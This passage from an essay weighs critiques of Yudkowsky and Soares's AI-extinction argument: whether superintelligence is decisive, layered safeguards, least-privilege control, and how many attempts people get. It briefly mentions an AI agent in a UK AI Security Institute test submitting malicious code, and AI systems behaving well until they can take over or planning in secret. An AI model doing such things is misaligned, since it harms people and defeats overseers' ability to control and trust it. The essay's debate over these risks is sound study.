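This fits what the book's defenders say. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their story about an AI that can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives reasons to doubt that the advantage would be large enough. She argues that people owe most of their power to the knowledge and institutions they share rather than to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. She also observes that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. The elephant example is weaker, because elephants have little reason to want to rule gnats.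 The Manhattan Project example counts mainly against a large advantage for a single AI somewhat more intelligent than a person. As Grace acknowledges, a large group of AI systems might share knowledge and coordinate better than people do.

### Safeguards that each help a little

The word "only" makes the conclusion much stronger, because it implies that no other measure could bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The philosopher William MacAskill rejects this in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He puts the risk from AI between 1 and 10 percent, depending on the definition, and prefers what he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI development.

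If the risk starts at 30 percent and ten measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, about 3 percent is left (30 percent × 0.8^10). If the AI has a counter to everything, measures aimed at stopping it remove nothing, and the risk stays at 30 percent. Assuming an unbeatable opponent can therefore make useful work look pointless. But the 3 percent figure assumes that the measures don't share a weakness. If one mistake about how AI systems behave would defeat all ten, the risk could be much closer to 30 percent than to 3.

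MacAskill worries about the practical effects too. He describes trying to persuade a potential donor to start funding AI safety. This person took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they believed would never happen. This is only one story, and another participant replied that MacAskill's easier measures wouldn't bring the risk below 50 percent.

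Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if you presume a superintelligence, controlling it sounds like building a "galaxy brain" and keeping it in a box. They would rather limit what AI systems can do, for example by giving each one only the access its task requires and by installing automatic cut-offs. They think such methods can succeed because they don't expect AI to be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. The AI Futures Project accepts these methods for early systems but doubts that AI will stay that limited.

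### How many attempts people get

The book's defenders say that critics misstate its view of current safety work. Harms imagines Yudkowsky saying that this work is relevant but insufficient. He compares the situation to an asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. What engineers already know about spacecraft would help, but a failed attempt would still kill everyone.

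Barnett and colleagues think people will get many attempts, because AI systems will pass through a long stage in which they are neither helpless nor unstoppable. They compare AI systems at this stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world. The AI agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test, whose malicious code a human maintainer rejected, seems to belong to this stage.

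Harms agrees that such failures are useful. He doubts they amount to practice with an AI that could win, since a weak system may have no reason to attempt a takeover and may behave well until it has one. He says he doesn't know whether the first dangerous system will differ from earlier ones in this way, and that his argument doesn't depend on the answer.

Collier reports that Yudkowsky, responding to a draft of her review, denied that his arguments depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, but she thinks his certainty does. In the later discussion, she said she would agree with a book claiming that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. MacAskill similarly asks how anyone can be confident that all current and future safety work will be insufficient. A participant asked in response how anyone can be confident that it will be enough.

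Both questions are fair, but they bear on different conclusions. If nobody can show that the safeguards are good enough, that is a strong reason not to build a superintelligence yet. To show that only a worldwide ban would make a difference, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to establish that the safeguards will fail, and assuming that the AI has foreseen them doesn't establish this. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris makes a similar point in the discussion with MacAskill. He thinks much weaker claims than the book's would be enough for most of the decisions people face.

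### Findings that would change minds

Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if safeguards developed for weaker systems kept working on several generations of much more capable ones, including in tests where the systems knew about the safeguards and stood to gain by defeating them. Grace describes two other signs that a large advantage in intelligence might not be decisive: better advertisements would soon meet better resistance, and schemes slightly more complicated than today's would work, but more ambitious ones would collapse because too many unpredictable things happened.

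Their critics should worry more if a safeguard worked for several generations of AI and then failed suddenly, with no smaller failures beforehand. That would be evidence that experience with weaker systems doesn't prepare people for stronger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control depends on teams of skilled people, equipped with good AI tools of their own, being able to keep up. The critics should therefore also worry more if an AI repeatedly beat such teams in long contests where each side could hide its resources and change its plans.

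Researchers could run a test in biology, without a contest, by asking AI systems to design new organisms or drugs for harmless purposes and counting how many rounds of laboratory work each design needed before it worked as the system had predicted. If the number stayed high as the systems improved, Collier's biologists would have been right that intelligence can't replace experiments. If complicated designs began to work on the first attempt, an AI planning in secret would have far less need to run experiments that people might notice.
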